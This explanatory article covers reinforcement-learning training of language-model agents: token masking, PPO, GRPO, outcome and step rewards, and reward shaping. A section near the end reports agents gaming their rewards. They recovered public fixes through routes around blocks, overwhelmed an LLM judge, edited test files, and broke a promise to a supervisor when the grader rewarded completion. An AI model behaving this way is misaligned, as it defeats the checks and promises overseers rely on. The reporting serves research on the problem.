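# Training language-model agents with reinforcement learning in multi-step text environments: reward design, response length and invalid actions

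## How is a language model trained to act over many turns?

A language-model agent is a language model connected by a program to an environment where it can act, such as a text game, an online shop or a command line. The model reads a description of its situation, writes a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it completes the task or runs out of turns. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on its own attempts. The training program samples many attempts, a rule scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the better attempts more probable. This method is attractive because nobody has to write down the right command for each situation, but it is difficult because the score often comes only once, after dozens of commands and thousands of words of reasoning.

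Training can produce large gains. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters that completed 4.1% of the household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator. After 150 rounds of training with a standard method, it completed 72.8%. But runs can also go wrong in recognisable ways. Responses may shrink or grow, the agent may issue commands that the environment cannot carry out, its reasoning may become formulaic, or its success rate may rise for a hundred updates and then fall.

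### An episode in ALFWorld

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) translates scenes from a three-dimensional household simulator into text rooms that a player explores by typing. It is built on TextWorld, an engine for text adventure games. Its six kinds of task mostly involve finding an object, sometimes washing, heating or cooling it, and putting it somewhere. There are 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in rooms the agent knows from training, and 134 test tasks in new rooms.

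Feng and colleagues print the record of one attempt by a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained. The task is to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. At every step, the prompt contains the task, the number of steps so far, the last two observations and the commands that followed them, the current observation, and a list of the currently available commands. The prompt also contains instructions to reason step by step inside "think" tags and then give one command from the list inside "action" tags.

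The first observation places the agent in the middle of a room and lists 36 cabinets, drawers, appliances and surfaces, but no egg. The model writes that people usually keep eggs in the fridge, then gives the command to go there. The fridge is closed, so the model opens it, and the next observation lists a bowl, a pan, a plate and a potato. The agent then finds no eggs on one countertop and three on the other. It takes an egg, goes to the microwave, opens it, heats the egg, returns to the first countertop and puts the egg down, which completes the task with the tenth command. Under Feng and colleagues' rule, the reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure, with a penalty of 0.1 for an *invalid action*, a response that the environment cannot carry out. Just before heating the egg, three turns after picking it up, the model writes that the egg is still on the countertop. The command is still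 correct, and the error in the reasoning does not affect the reward.

A *turn* is one exchange, in which the agent reads an observation and writes a response containing an action. The *response length* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in that response, including any reasoning. An *episode* is the whole attempt, and its *episode length* is the number of turns, which is ten in this example. A *trajectory* is the full record of the episode's observations, responses, actions and rewards. An *outcome reward* comes at the end and depends on whether the agent completed the task, while a *step reward* is given for a single turn before the end. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The expression $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes response $y_t$ given the prompt $h_t$ at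 turn $t$.

Each observation covers only the agent's present location and the effect of its last action, while the true state of the game includes the contents of every closed drawer. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) therefore describes the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, with a hidden state, a rule by which actions change it, a reward, and observations that reveal part of the state. A good policy has to use its history, since an observation of countertop 1 looks the same whether or not the agent has already checked the fridge. Failures are especially uninformative because ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after a failed command, whatever the reason. Shridhar and colleagues noticed that an agent that always picks its most probable command tends to repeat the one that just failed.

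### Which tokens the update changes

A trajectory is one long text by two writers. The model wrote the reasoning and the commands; the simulator wrote the observations. Training should alter the probability of the model's part only, and the reason drops out of the mathematics. The log-probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ splits into two sums:

$$\log P_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\;+\;\sum_t \log P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1}\mid \text{state}_t,\,y_t)$$

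The second sum covers the observations $o_{t+1}$ and does not contain $\theta$. What is in the fridge does not depend on the model's weights, so the gradient of that sum is zero.

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including observations, so software that treats the trajectory as one string will compute a gradient for all of it. A mask prevents this. It is a list with a 1 for every token the model wrote and a 0 for every token from outside, and the loss counts only the tokens marked 1. The tokens marked 0 stay in the prompt, so the model still reads them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that without the mask the model learns to predict a search engine's output as though that output were its own choice. It also recommends building the mask segment by segment during the episode and checking that it contains at least one 1. *Can Compact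 Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) gives a related reason to use a mask with small search agents, which is that capacity used to reproduce retrieved documents can't be used to learn when and how to search.

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and got better performance with response masking than without it. This is thin evidence because it comes from one puzzle and one small model, but the derivation hardly needs more support.

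### Whole trajectories or single turns

There are two ways to feed an episode to the optimiser. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues concatenate the whole episode into one training sample, so each token has the entire history before it. This preserves the episode as it happened but uses a lot of memory. Feng and colleagues report that an ALFWorld episode can run to 50 turns and over 20,000 tokens. In *RAGEN*, a 7-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on the shopping environment WebShop with four H100 processors.

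The alternative is to split the trajectory so that each turn is its own sample with its own prompt. Feng and colleagues do this, as do Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *ARLArena*, a comparison of training methods. Prompts then stay short however long the episode lasts. In ALFWorld, Feng and colleagues cap prompts at 2,048 tokens and responses at 512. But the agent, which already sees only part of the environment, also loses information from earlier turns. With a history of two turns, the contents of the fridge have dropped out of the prompt by turn 6 of the egg episode. The template also carries over only past observations and commands, not past reasoning.

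Cutting episodes into single turns also produces more samples per round. Feng and colleagues collect 128 episodes per round. If every episode ran to the 50-turn limit, they would have 6,400 samples, enough for 25 updates at their batch size of 256. By the last update, the data is stale, because the model has changed since it produced them. In *ARLArena*, Wang and colleagues varied this staleness on ALFWorld by changing how much data they collected each round. Success fell from 60.8% at the lowest staleness to 52.7% at the highest.

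### From a reward to an update

The basic rule of this family of methods is the policy gradient. For each token $y_i$ that the model wrote, with $c_i$ standing for all the text before it, the update follows

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid c_i)\big]$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes the token more probable. The *advantage* $\hat A_i$ measures how much better the response or trajectory did than some baseline. The update makes the token more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the larger the advantage's magnitude, the stronger the update.

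This formula holds for data from the current policy. Episodes are slow to collect, so in practice each batch serves for several updates, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that doing this naively often produces destructively large changes. Their method, PPO, keeps track of the *importance ratio*, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it:

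$$\rho_i(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid c_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid c_i)}$$

The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as updates accumulate. PPO then maximises

$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\min\big(\rho_i\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\big]$$

where clip replaces a ratio outside the interval by the nearer end of it, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Because of the minimum, *clipping* acts on one side only, and which side depends on the sign of the advantage:

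| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | pushes probability up | pushes probability up | clipped, no push |
| Negative advantage | clipped, no push | pushes probability down | pushes probability down |

Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the model sampled it. PPO stops pushing that probability up once it passes 0.12 if the token's advantage is positive, and stops pushing it down once it falls below 0.08 if the advantage is negative. In the other two corners of the table, the probability has moved the wrong way, falling below 0.08 despite a positive advantage or rising above 0.12 despite a negative one, and PPO applies the correction at full strength. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further but doesn't strictly limit it, because updates driven by other tokens change the same weights and can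 still move it.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot-control tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82, and removing it lowered the average to −0.39, worse than random. Their networks had two layers of 64 units, so the results are only weak evidence about language models, although language-model training adopted the formula almost unchanged.

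The objective often also includes a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from the start of training. The penalty subtracts $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The best value of $\beta$ is unsettled. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on small TextWorld quests and, with everything else equal, reached 43% success at $\beta=0.001$, 66% at 0.005 and 78% at 0.01. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues dropped the penalty, and their PPO runs reached higher peaks and stayed stable for longer. The two studies used different environments, so neither result refutes the other.

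The other term is a bonus for *entropy*, $-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens $v$. Entropy is 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two tokens and 0.06 when it is split 99 to 1. A policy with very low entropy produces nearly the same text each time, so training has few different responses to compare.

### Where the advantage comes from

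In PPO the baseline comes from a *critic*, a learned function $V$ that predicts the reward still to come from a given point in the text. Suppose a success is worth 1 and the critic predicts 0.3 at the start of the egg episode and 0.9 once the egg is in the microwave. The simplest advantage estimate is the final reward minus the prediction, which gives 0.7 for the opening turn and 0.1 for the late one. A common refinement, generalised advantage estimation, gives most of the credit to the moments when the prediction jumps. Either way, turns can receive different advantages even though only the end of the episode earned a reward. But the critic takes memory to store and compute to train, and its predictions can be wrong.

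Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without a critic. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The training program samples a *group*, several trajectories that start from the same task, and compares them with one another. Trajectory $j$, with total reward $R_j$, gets the advantage

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

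and every token the model wrote in that trajectory receives the same value. The clipped objective stays as it was.

If two of eight trajectories succeed with a reward of 1 and the other six fail with a reward of 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each success then gets $0.75/0.433=+1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives 1.62 and −0.54.) Rewarding success with 10 instead of 1 leaves these values unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. The values do depend on how rare an outcome is, so a single success among eight trajectories gets +2.65 and a single failure gets −2.65.

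Some researchers leave out the division. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues only subtract the mean in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so the same group yields +0.75 and −0.25. Feng and colleagues tried their own method, GiGPO, which adds comparisons between single steps, with and without the division. Leaving it out helped on the harder tasks and made little difference elsewhere.

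If all eight trajectories fail, or all eight succeed, every $R_j$ equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a group takes as much computation to collect as any other, but the policy learns nothing from its rewards. Groups in which every attempt fails are normal early in training. A model that succeeds 4.1% of the time would fail all eight attempts in about 72% of groups if every task were equally hard, and the real share is higher because tasks vary in difficulty. Small penalties can produce large advantages in these groups. If eight attempts fail and four of them carry a penalty of 0.1, the formula gives those four an advantage of −1 and the others +1, about the same size as the advantages that separate success from failure in other groups. The policy then learns to avoid the penalty but learns nothing about the task.

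It is unclear whether the critic, which PPO uses and GRPO does not, improves results. Over three runs each on ALFWorld, Feng and colleagues measured success rates of 54.4% for PPO and 72.8% for GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but 80.4% for PPO and 77.6% for GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model. The gap for the larger model is well within the spread between runs. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues found that PPO did better on Sokoban and a simple gambling task, while GRPO did better on WebShop and FrozenLake. They suggest that the critic's predictions are hard to learn in FrozenLake because the game often moves the player at random.

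### The environments

A handful of environments supply most of the controlled results.

| Environment | Task | Turn limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Find, prepare and place household objects | 50 | Outcome: 10 or 0, with 0.1 off for invalid actions, in Feng and colleagues |
| WebShop | Search a simulated shop and buy an item that fits a request | 15 | Outcome: as for ALFWorld |
| TextWorld | Complete a quest in a generated text adventure | 12 or 24, depending on size, in Wang and Ammanabrolu | Outcome: 1 for success; step rewards optional |
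| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets, with no way to pull them back | 5 in *RAGEN*, 15 in *ARLArena* | Step and outcome, in *RAGEN*: −0.1 per action, +1 per box on target, −1 per box off target, +10 for completion |
| FrozenLake | Cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole | 5 | Outcome: 1 or 0 |
| Two-armed bandit | Choose between two named options | 1 | A sure 0.15, or 1 with probability 0.25 |

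The four environments test different things. WebShop, which has over 1.1 million products, lets a language model use what it already knows. In Sokoban, the agent has to plan ahead because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. In FrozenLake, the agent moves in its intended direction only one time in three. The bandit tests only whether the agent will learn to prefer an option that usually gives no reward but has a higher average reward.

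Studies that use the same benchmark can also set different tasks. Feng and colleagues list the available commands in every ALFWorld prompt. Wang and Ammanabrolu withhold the list, so the agent has to compose valid commands from the observation alone. Their untrained models completed no tasks under this setup, so they had to start by training the models to imitate 300 demonstrations. In WebShop, most studies allow up to 15 turns per run, while *RAGEN* allows 5. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods.

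### How the field got here

Researchers used reinforcement learning on text games before they used large language models. In 2015 Karthik Narasimhan, Tejas Kulkarni and Regina Barzilay trained a network on text games with deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible command. In 2018 TextWorld gave researchers a supply of generated games. ALFWorld's own agent, introduced in 2020, learned by imitating an expert, without any reward, and solved 40% of the text tasks in familiar rooms and 35% in new ones. In 2023 Thomas Carta and colleagues published GLAM, which used a pretrained language model as the policy and trained it with PPO in a text version of a grid world. The model scored each command on a fixed list instead of writing free text, and those scores gave the action probabilities.

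In 2024, Yifei Zhou and colleagues introduced ArCHer for longer exchanges. A critic scores whole utterances across turns, and a policy gradient trains the tokens inside each utterance. Feng and colleagues object to the extra value networks this needs. After GRPO succeeded in mathematics, much of the work on agents dropped the critic and compared trajectories within a group instead, with *RAGEN* and GiGPO among the early examples in 2025. The method has changed little since. The GRPO baseline of Jung and colleagues in 2026 still samples eight trajectories per task, masks the observations, and gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. In the egg episode, the fruitless trip to the fridge and the heating of the egg would get the same credit.

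## What does a reward for finishing the task teach the agent?

An outcome reward needs only a program that checks whether the task is finished. In ALFWorld, the simulator already tracks where the egg is and whether it is hot, so the check adds almost no computation and works for every training task. For code, a program can run unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what the code does. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on the training of an open coding model, calls this a reliable and scalable signal. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), verified task completion was the only reward for DeepSWE, one of the leading open-source software agents of its time.

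A completion check is also hard to get wrong. If the designer adds a reward for picking up the egg, the agent may learn to pick it up and put it down repeatedly. Checking whether a hot egg is on the countertop tests for the goal itself and leaves the agent free to choose how to reach it.

### How far completion alone takes a small model

Wang and Ammanabrolu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with PPO on TextWorld games they generated, rewarding it only for finishing. In one game, the player has to take a keycard from a case, unlock a chest with it, open the chest and take out a calendar. They varied the number of rooms and objects across games but kept the shortest solution at four commands.

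| Game | Success before training | Success after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms, 3 objects | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 2 rooms, 12 objects | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 8 rooms, 12 objects | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The success rate on the smallest game rises by 71 percentage points. The paper calls this an 88% improvement, but 88% is the final success rate. The paper states a limit of 12 turns, but elsewhere it reports 0.80 for 12 turns and 0.88 for 16, so this result probably used the 16-turn limit. Each success rate comes from 100 held-out games, which gives a standard error of about 5 points for rates near one half, so the difference between 0.54 and 0.51 is noise. Extra objects seem to lower the success rate more than extra rooms, but the difference is too small to be sure.

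Some of what the model learned carried over to larger games. After training only on the smallest games, it completed 27% of the largest ones, compared with 3% for the untrained model. After training on games with eight rooms and three objects, it completed 51% of the largest games, as many as when it was trained on them directly.

The result also depends on the training algorithm. With GRPO instead of PPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 0.15 to 0.18 on the smallest game, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 0.65 to 0.79, compared with 0.98 under PPO. But Feng and colleagues found that GRPO did better than PPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, so these results don't show that GRPO is worse in general.

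Outcome rewards fail most clearly when the agent rarely succeeds. On SWE-Gym, a set of real programming tasks, Wang and Ammanabrolu trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and gave a reward only if the code passed the whole test suite. The score rose from 4% to 4.2%. At that success rate, about 85% of groups of four attempts contain only failures, which provide no training signal. When the reward was instead the share of tests passed, the score reached 22%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the second reward, because the paper also scores SWE-Gym by the share of tests passed, and the evaluation used only 25 test tasks. Replacing the real tests with tests written by another language model gave 7.2% or 9.3%, depending on the model, which supports using a real check where one exists.

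### What the reward cannot distinguish

Because GRPO gives every step in a trajectory the same advantage, rewarding a success also makes the mistakes within it more likely. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), on agents that analyse satellite images, warns that a model may learn to produce erroneous actions deliberately as a result. GRPO also penalises good steps in failed trajectories. *STEP* (2025) shows pairs of attempts at computer and phone tasks that are alike until one goes wrong, and the failed attempt's good early steps receive the same penalty as the mistake.

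Successful trajectories often contain flawed steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of agents that answer questions through several rounds of document search. In the version trained only on outcomes, 40.3% of the trajectories with a correct final answer contained at least one flawed earlier step. That system learned from pairs of better and worse trajectories rather than from a policy gradient, but its training also did not penalize flawed steps when the final answer was correct.

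It would be too quick to conclude that outcome rewards teach mistakes. One lucky episode reinforces a bad action, but the same action also appears in failures, where the update pushes it down. Averaged over many episodes, and leaving aside clipping and the rescaling of advantages, the push on an action $a$ in situation $s$ is proportional to

$$P(\text{success}\mid s,a)-P(\text{success}\mid s)$$

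where the second term is the chance of success averaged over the actions the policy would choose there. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time from some point, but only 40% of the time after a certain mistake. The average push on the mistake is negative, so enough data will discourage it. Now suppose the mistake costs two turns out of fifty and the chance of success stays at 60%. The average push is zero. The agent can go on making that mistake forever, because nothing in the reward depends on it.

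Even recoverable mistakes may hurt the agent later. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) finds that failed actions left in an agent's history lower its chance of completing the rest of the task. An outcome reward reflects this effect only when it turns a success into a failure, so a successful trajectory full of failed commands earns the same reward as one with none.

One would therefore expect outcome training to produce agents that finish more often and recover well, without necessarily choosing better at each turn.

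### Better episodes without better steps

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached roughly that conclusion in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO, and compared them with the same models before training. The tasks included FrozenLake, database queries, tool calls and DeepCoder-MT, in which the agent submits a program, reads the unit-test results and revises the program for up to ten turns.

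Their measure of success, which Zhai and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026, has two settings:

$$\operatorname{Pass@}(K,T)=\Pr\big[\text{at least one of }K\text{ attempts succeeds within }T\text{ turns}\big]$$

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success within $T$ turns, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is $1-0.9^8\approx57\%$. Raising the number of attempts $K$ shows whether a model can solve a task at all, while raising the turn limit $T$ shows how much it gains from continuing a single attempt.

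The trained models stayed ahead of the untrained ones as $K$ rose, up to 128 attempts. In earlier studies of single-turn tasks, the untrained model caught up when given enough attempts, which suggested that training only made existing solutions more frequent. For these agents, training seems to have made it possible to solve some tasks that the untrained models could not solve in a practical number of attempts.

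The trained model's lead over the untrained one depended on having enough turns. On DeepCoder-MT with eight attempts, the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 59.0% of problems and the untrained one 48.3% when both had all ten turns. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved 29.2% and the untrained one 34.0%. An agent can still solve these problems under a short limit, because it may submit a complete program on its first turn and the prompt states how many turns remain. Varying the turn limit during training reduces this weakness.

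#### Comparing actions from the same situation

The two models reach different situations, so their success rates can't show whether the trained model chooses better actions. Zhu and colleagues therefore collected equal numbers of situations from both models' episodes and had each model propose 16 next actions for every situation. In DeepCoder-MT, they scored each action by the share of unit tests the submitted program passed. In their version of FrozenLake, where the player always moves as intended, they computed the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards.

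The trained model's actions were better on average than the untrained model's in only 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations. Its mean score was no higher, and may have been slightly lower.

The result reversed when the models had to continue after an error had been introduced. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues inserted random moves that took the player further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the agent's program so that it passed fewer tests.

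| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model acts better, all situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model acts better, after an inserted error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Trained model finishes the task after the error | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Untrained model finishes the task after the error | 22.9% | 38.6% |

These inserted errors are stand-ins for an agent's own mistakes, as the paper acknowledges, and the agent may find its own mistakes harder to notice. But a check on real mistakes gave a similar result. Both models were given 191 unfinished trajectories that contained failed tool calls, about half from each model. The trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model. The trained model's advantage also grew with the turn number, and early in an episode it sometimes did worse than the untrained model.

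During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average episode reward gradually rose by 0.331, while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues measured the step score on 512 fixed situations taken from the untrained model's episodes. The trained model would reach some of those situations less often, so part of the decline may come from its unfamiliarity with them. That explanation does not apply to the comparison in the table, which used situations drawn equally from both models.

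#### How ordinary actions add up to unusual episodes

Zhu and colleagues used action probabilities to investigate how a model can solve new tasks without choosing better actions in general. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they computed the negative logarithm of the probability that the untrained model assigned to each action, so less likely actions scored higher. The mean was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the untrained model's own, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

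For whole trajectories they added up a different quantity,

$$\mathrm{LLR}=\sum_t\big[\log\pi_{\text{trained}}(y_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_{\text{untrained}}(y_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

which is positive when the trained model gives the recorded responses a higher probability. It reached about 228 for successful trajectories of the trained model and 26 for successful trajectories of the untrained one. Length does not explain the gap: among pairs of trajectories with nearly equal token counts, the difference was still 185.9. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the model better at stringing together actions that were each plausible already, into long sequences that the untrained model would hardly ever produce.

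This account is reasonable, but the numbers support it less firmly than they seem to. The first measure covers only the actions, while the second also covers the reasoning, so a change in how the model phrases its thoughts would raise the second without affecting the first. A model also tends to give its own samples a higher probability than another model gives them. The 228 shows that the policy changed a lot, but we can't tell from it which part of the change produced the successes. The experiments with inserted errors are better evidence because they measure what the agent does after an error.

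### Does a unit test undervalue an exploratory step?

Scoring every submitted program by its unit tests assumes that a good step would also be a good final answer, which is doubtful in DeepCoder-MT. An agent with ten submissions loses nothing if the first fails, and a crude program can reveal which cases the tests cover, so it may be the most useful one to submit even if it passes few tests. An agent that learned to probe the tests before trying to solve the problem would show the pattern Zhu and colleagues found on this task, with lower step scores, higher episode rewards and an advantage that appears late.

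So the decline of 0.097 probably overstates the loss of quality, but it is unlikely to be all measurement error. If the weak early programs were deliberate probes, a model told that it had only a few turns left should have stopped probing, yet the trained model did worse than the untrained one under those conditions. Writing weak programs early helps when the model has ten turns but hurts when it has three, which is a real limitation whether or not those programs were probes.

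FrozenLake avoids the problem with unit tests, but its step scores and outcome reward treat delay differently. The step scores shrink by 5% for every turn of delay, so a two-turn detour lowers a move's score by about 10%. The outcome reward is the same for any route that arrives in time. Some of the trained model's poor performance may come from taking slow routes, which its reward never discouraged.

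A fairer score for a step would be the share of continuations from it that succeed. Zhu and colleagues measured this only after inserted errors, where the trained model did clearly better. Methods that assign credit to individual steps try to provide this information during training. One of them, GiGPO, improved step quality on FrozenLake in these experiments, but not consistently on DeepCoder-MT.

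### Passing the check without doing the task

The outcome reward has a more serious flaw when the check on whether the agent finished can be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides the share of responses that a check accepts into two parts, $p=p_G+p_H$, where $p_G$ is the share of genuine solutions and $p_H$ is the share that passes without being correct. The reward depends only on the sum, so training can raise it by raising either part. If false solutions are easier to find, the reward may go up while correctness goes down, which is called *reward hacking*.

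An agent in a household simulator has little opportunity to earn the reward without doing the task, because the check reads the simulator's own state and the agent can change that state only through the game's commands. A coding agent has more opportunity because it works in a real file system, often with internet access. Many of its training tasks come from bugs that already have a public fix, which the agent may be able to find.

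Before training Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen developers removed the obvious routes to these fixes, including the links from each local project to its public copy. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the agent found other routes later in training. It reconnected the project to GitHub or downloaded the history with general-purpose tools. Cutting off the network would have prevented legitimate work such as installing packages, so the developers instead blocked any command that combined a repository address with a download tool. Manual inspection then showed that the cheating had effectively stopped. The average episode in the run with the block grew from 50 to 130 turns. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes the same behaviour in separate work, where the developers responded by disabling the version-control commands and hiding the project's history.

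An agent can also exploit a success check that relies on a language model. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of agents in simulated apps, used its success check as a training reward. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judging model until it accepted wrong results. Adding a check on style stopped this.

None of these accounts measures how much training increased the cheating, but Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in multi-turn coding environments with exploitable flaws. They tested it on held-out programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests. The rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on these tasks, but only slightly on a second set of such tasks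 built from real software projects.

Khursheed and colleagues first trained some models on written principles that included never gaming an evaluation, but those models also learned to cheat on the coding tasks. Mixing in conversations that rewarded following the principles, at about a quarter of the training data, made no difference on those tasks. Because every training environment was exploitable by design, the experiment shows how readily an agent learns to cheat when cheating is rewarded, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training leads to cheating.

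Closing the loopholes seems to work better. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tool tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, took shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the related DeepSeek-V3. Simple changes to the environments cut the rate of shortcuts by 87.7% without lowering task success.

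### What the agent may learn about its grader

An agent that cheats may have learned a single trick, such as editing a test file, or it may have learned a broader strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, an agent with the broader strategy looks exactly like one whose goal is to do the task.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one thing and company leadership that prefers the opposite. They swapped these preferences for the other copy. If each copy then does what it was taught its grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader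 rewards.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the agent promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run.

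The evidence comes from a single run, and the tasks were mostly short and simple. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with a reward for passing unit tests and no supervision of the steps. Both had learned to edit the test files. On a harmless matter of coding style, the tendency to side with the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

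## How can reward be assigned to single steps?

Single turns can be given their own credit in two ways, which papers often describe in the same words. A designer can add new rewards, such as 0.1 for picking up the egg, which changes the total that training maximises. Or the training program can keep the outcome reward as the only reward and redistribute it, so that some turns of an episode get a larger advantage than others. New rewards add information about the task, but they can make a useless behaviour the highest-scoring one. Redistribution mostly avoids that danger, but it uses only the outcomes, so there is no credit to assign when every attempt fails.

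### Adding rewards along the way

Wang and Ammanabrolu tested how often to give rewards for intermediate steps, using the ones built into the game. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 3,000 episodes on a standard set of TextWorld quests, using two algorithms, PPO and RLOO. RLOO has no critic and uses the mean reward of the other trajectories in the group as its baseline. Before this training, the model succeeded in 29% of games.

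| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (completion only) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.89 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The paper concludes that dense rewards significantly improve training and that RLOO is less sensitive to their density than PPO, but its table supports narrower claims. The densest rewards beat a reward for completion alone under both algorithms. At the middle density, PPO ended at the untrained model's score, while RLOO made the same 20-point gain as at the highest density. RLOO was therefore insensitive to density only between the two dense settings.

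Wang and Ammanabrolu warn that poorly designed intermediate rewards can misguide an agent, but this doesn't explain why the same rewards failed under PPO and worked under RLOO. The cause might be PPO's critic, which has to learn to predict a different pattern of rewards in each setting. The difference might also be due to chance, since there is only one figure per setting.

### Which added rewards are safe?

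An added reward can also let an agent earn more by repeating a step than by finishing the task. Suppose that finishing the egg task earns 1 and picking up the egg earns 0.1 every time. An agent that finishes in ten turns collects 1.1, while one that picks the egg up and puts it down again for all 50 turns collects 25 × 0.1 = 2.5. No choice of algorithm will fix this, because the better an algorithm is at maximising reward, the more reliably it will find the loop.

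In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards without this danger. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to the goal. The added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then the change in potential,

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no larger than 1 by which a reward shrinks for every turn of delay. Over an episode that visits the states $s_0,\dots,s_T$, the added rewards sum to

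$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. If all end states have potential 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent has no influence on where it starts. The added rewards therefore shift the return of every possible episode by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still the best.

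In the egg example, let the potential be 0.1 while the agent holds the egg and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma=0.95$. Picking up the egg earns 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Putting it down on the next turn earns −0.1, which is worth −0.095 after one turn of discounting, so repeating the loop now earns nothing.

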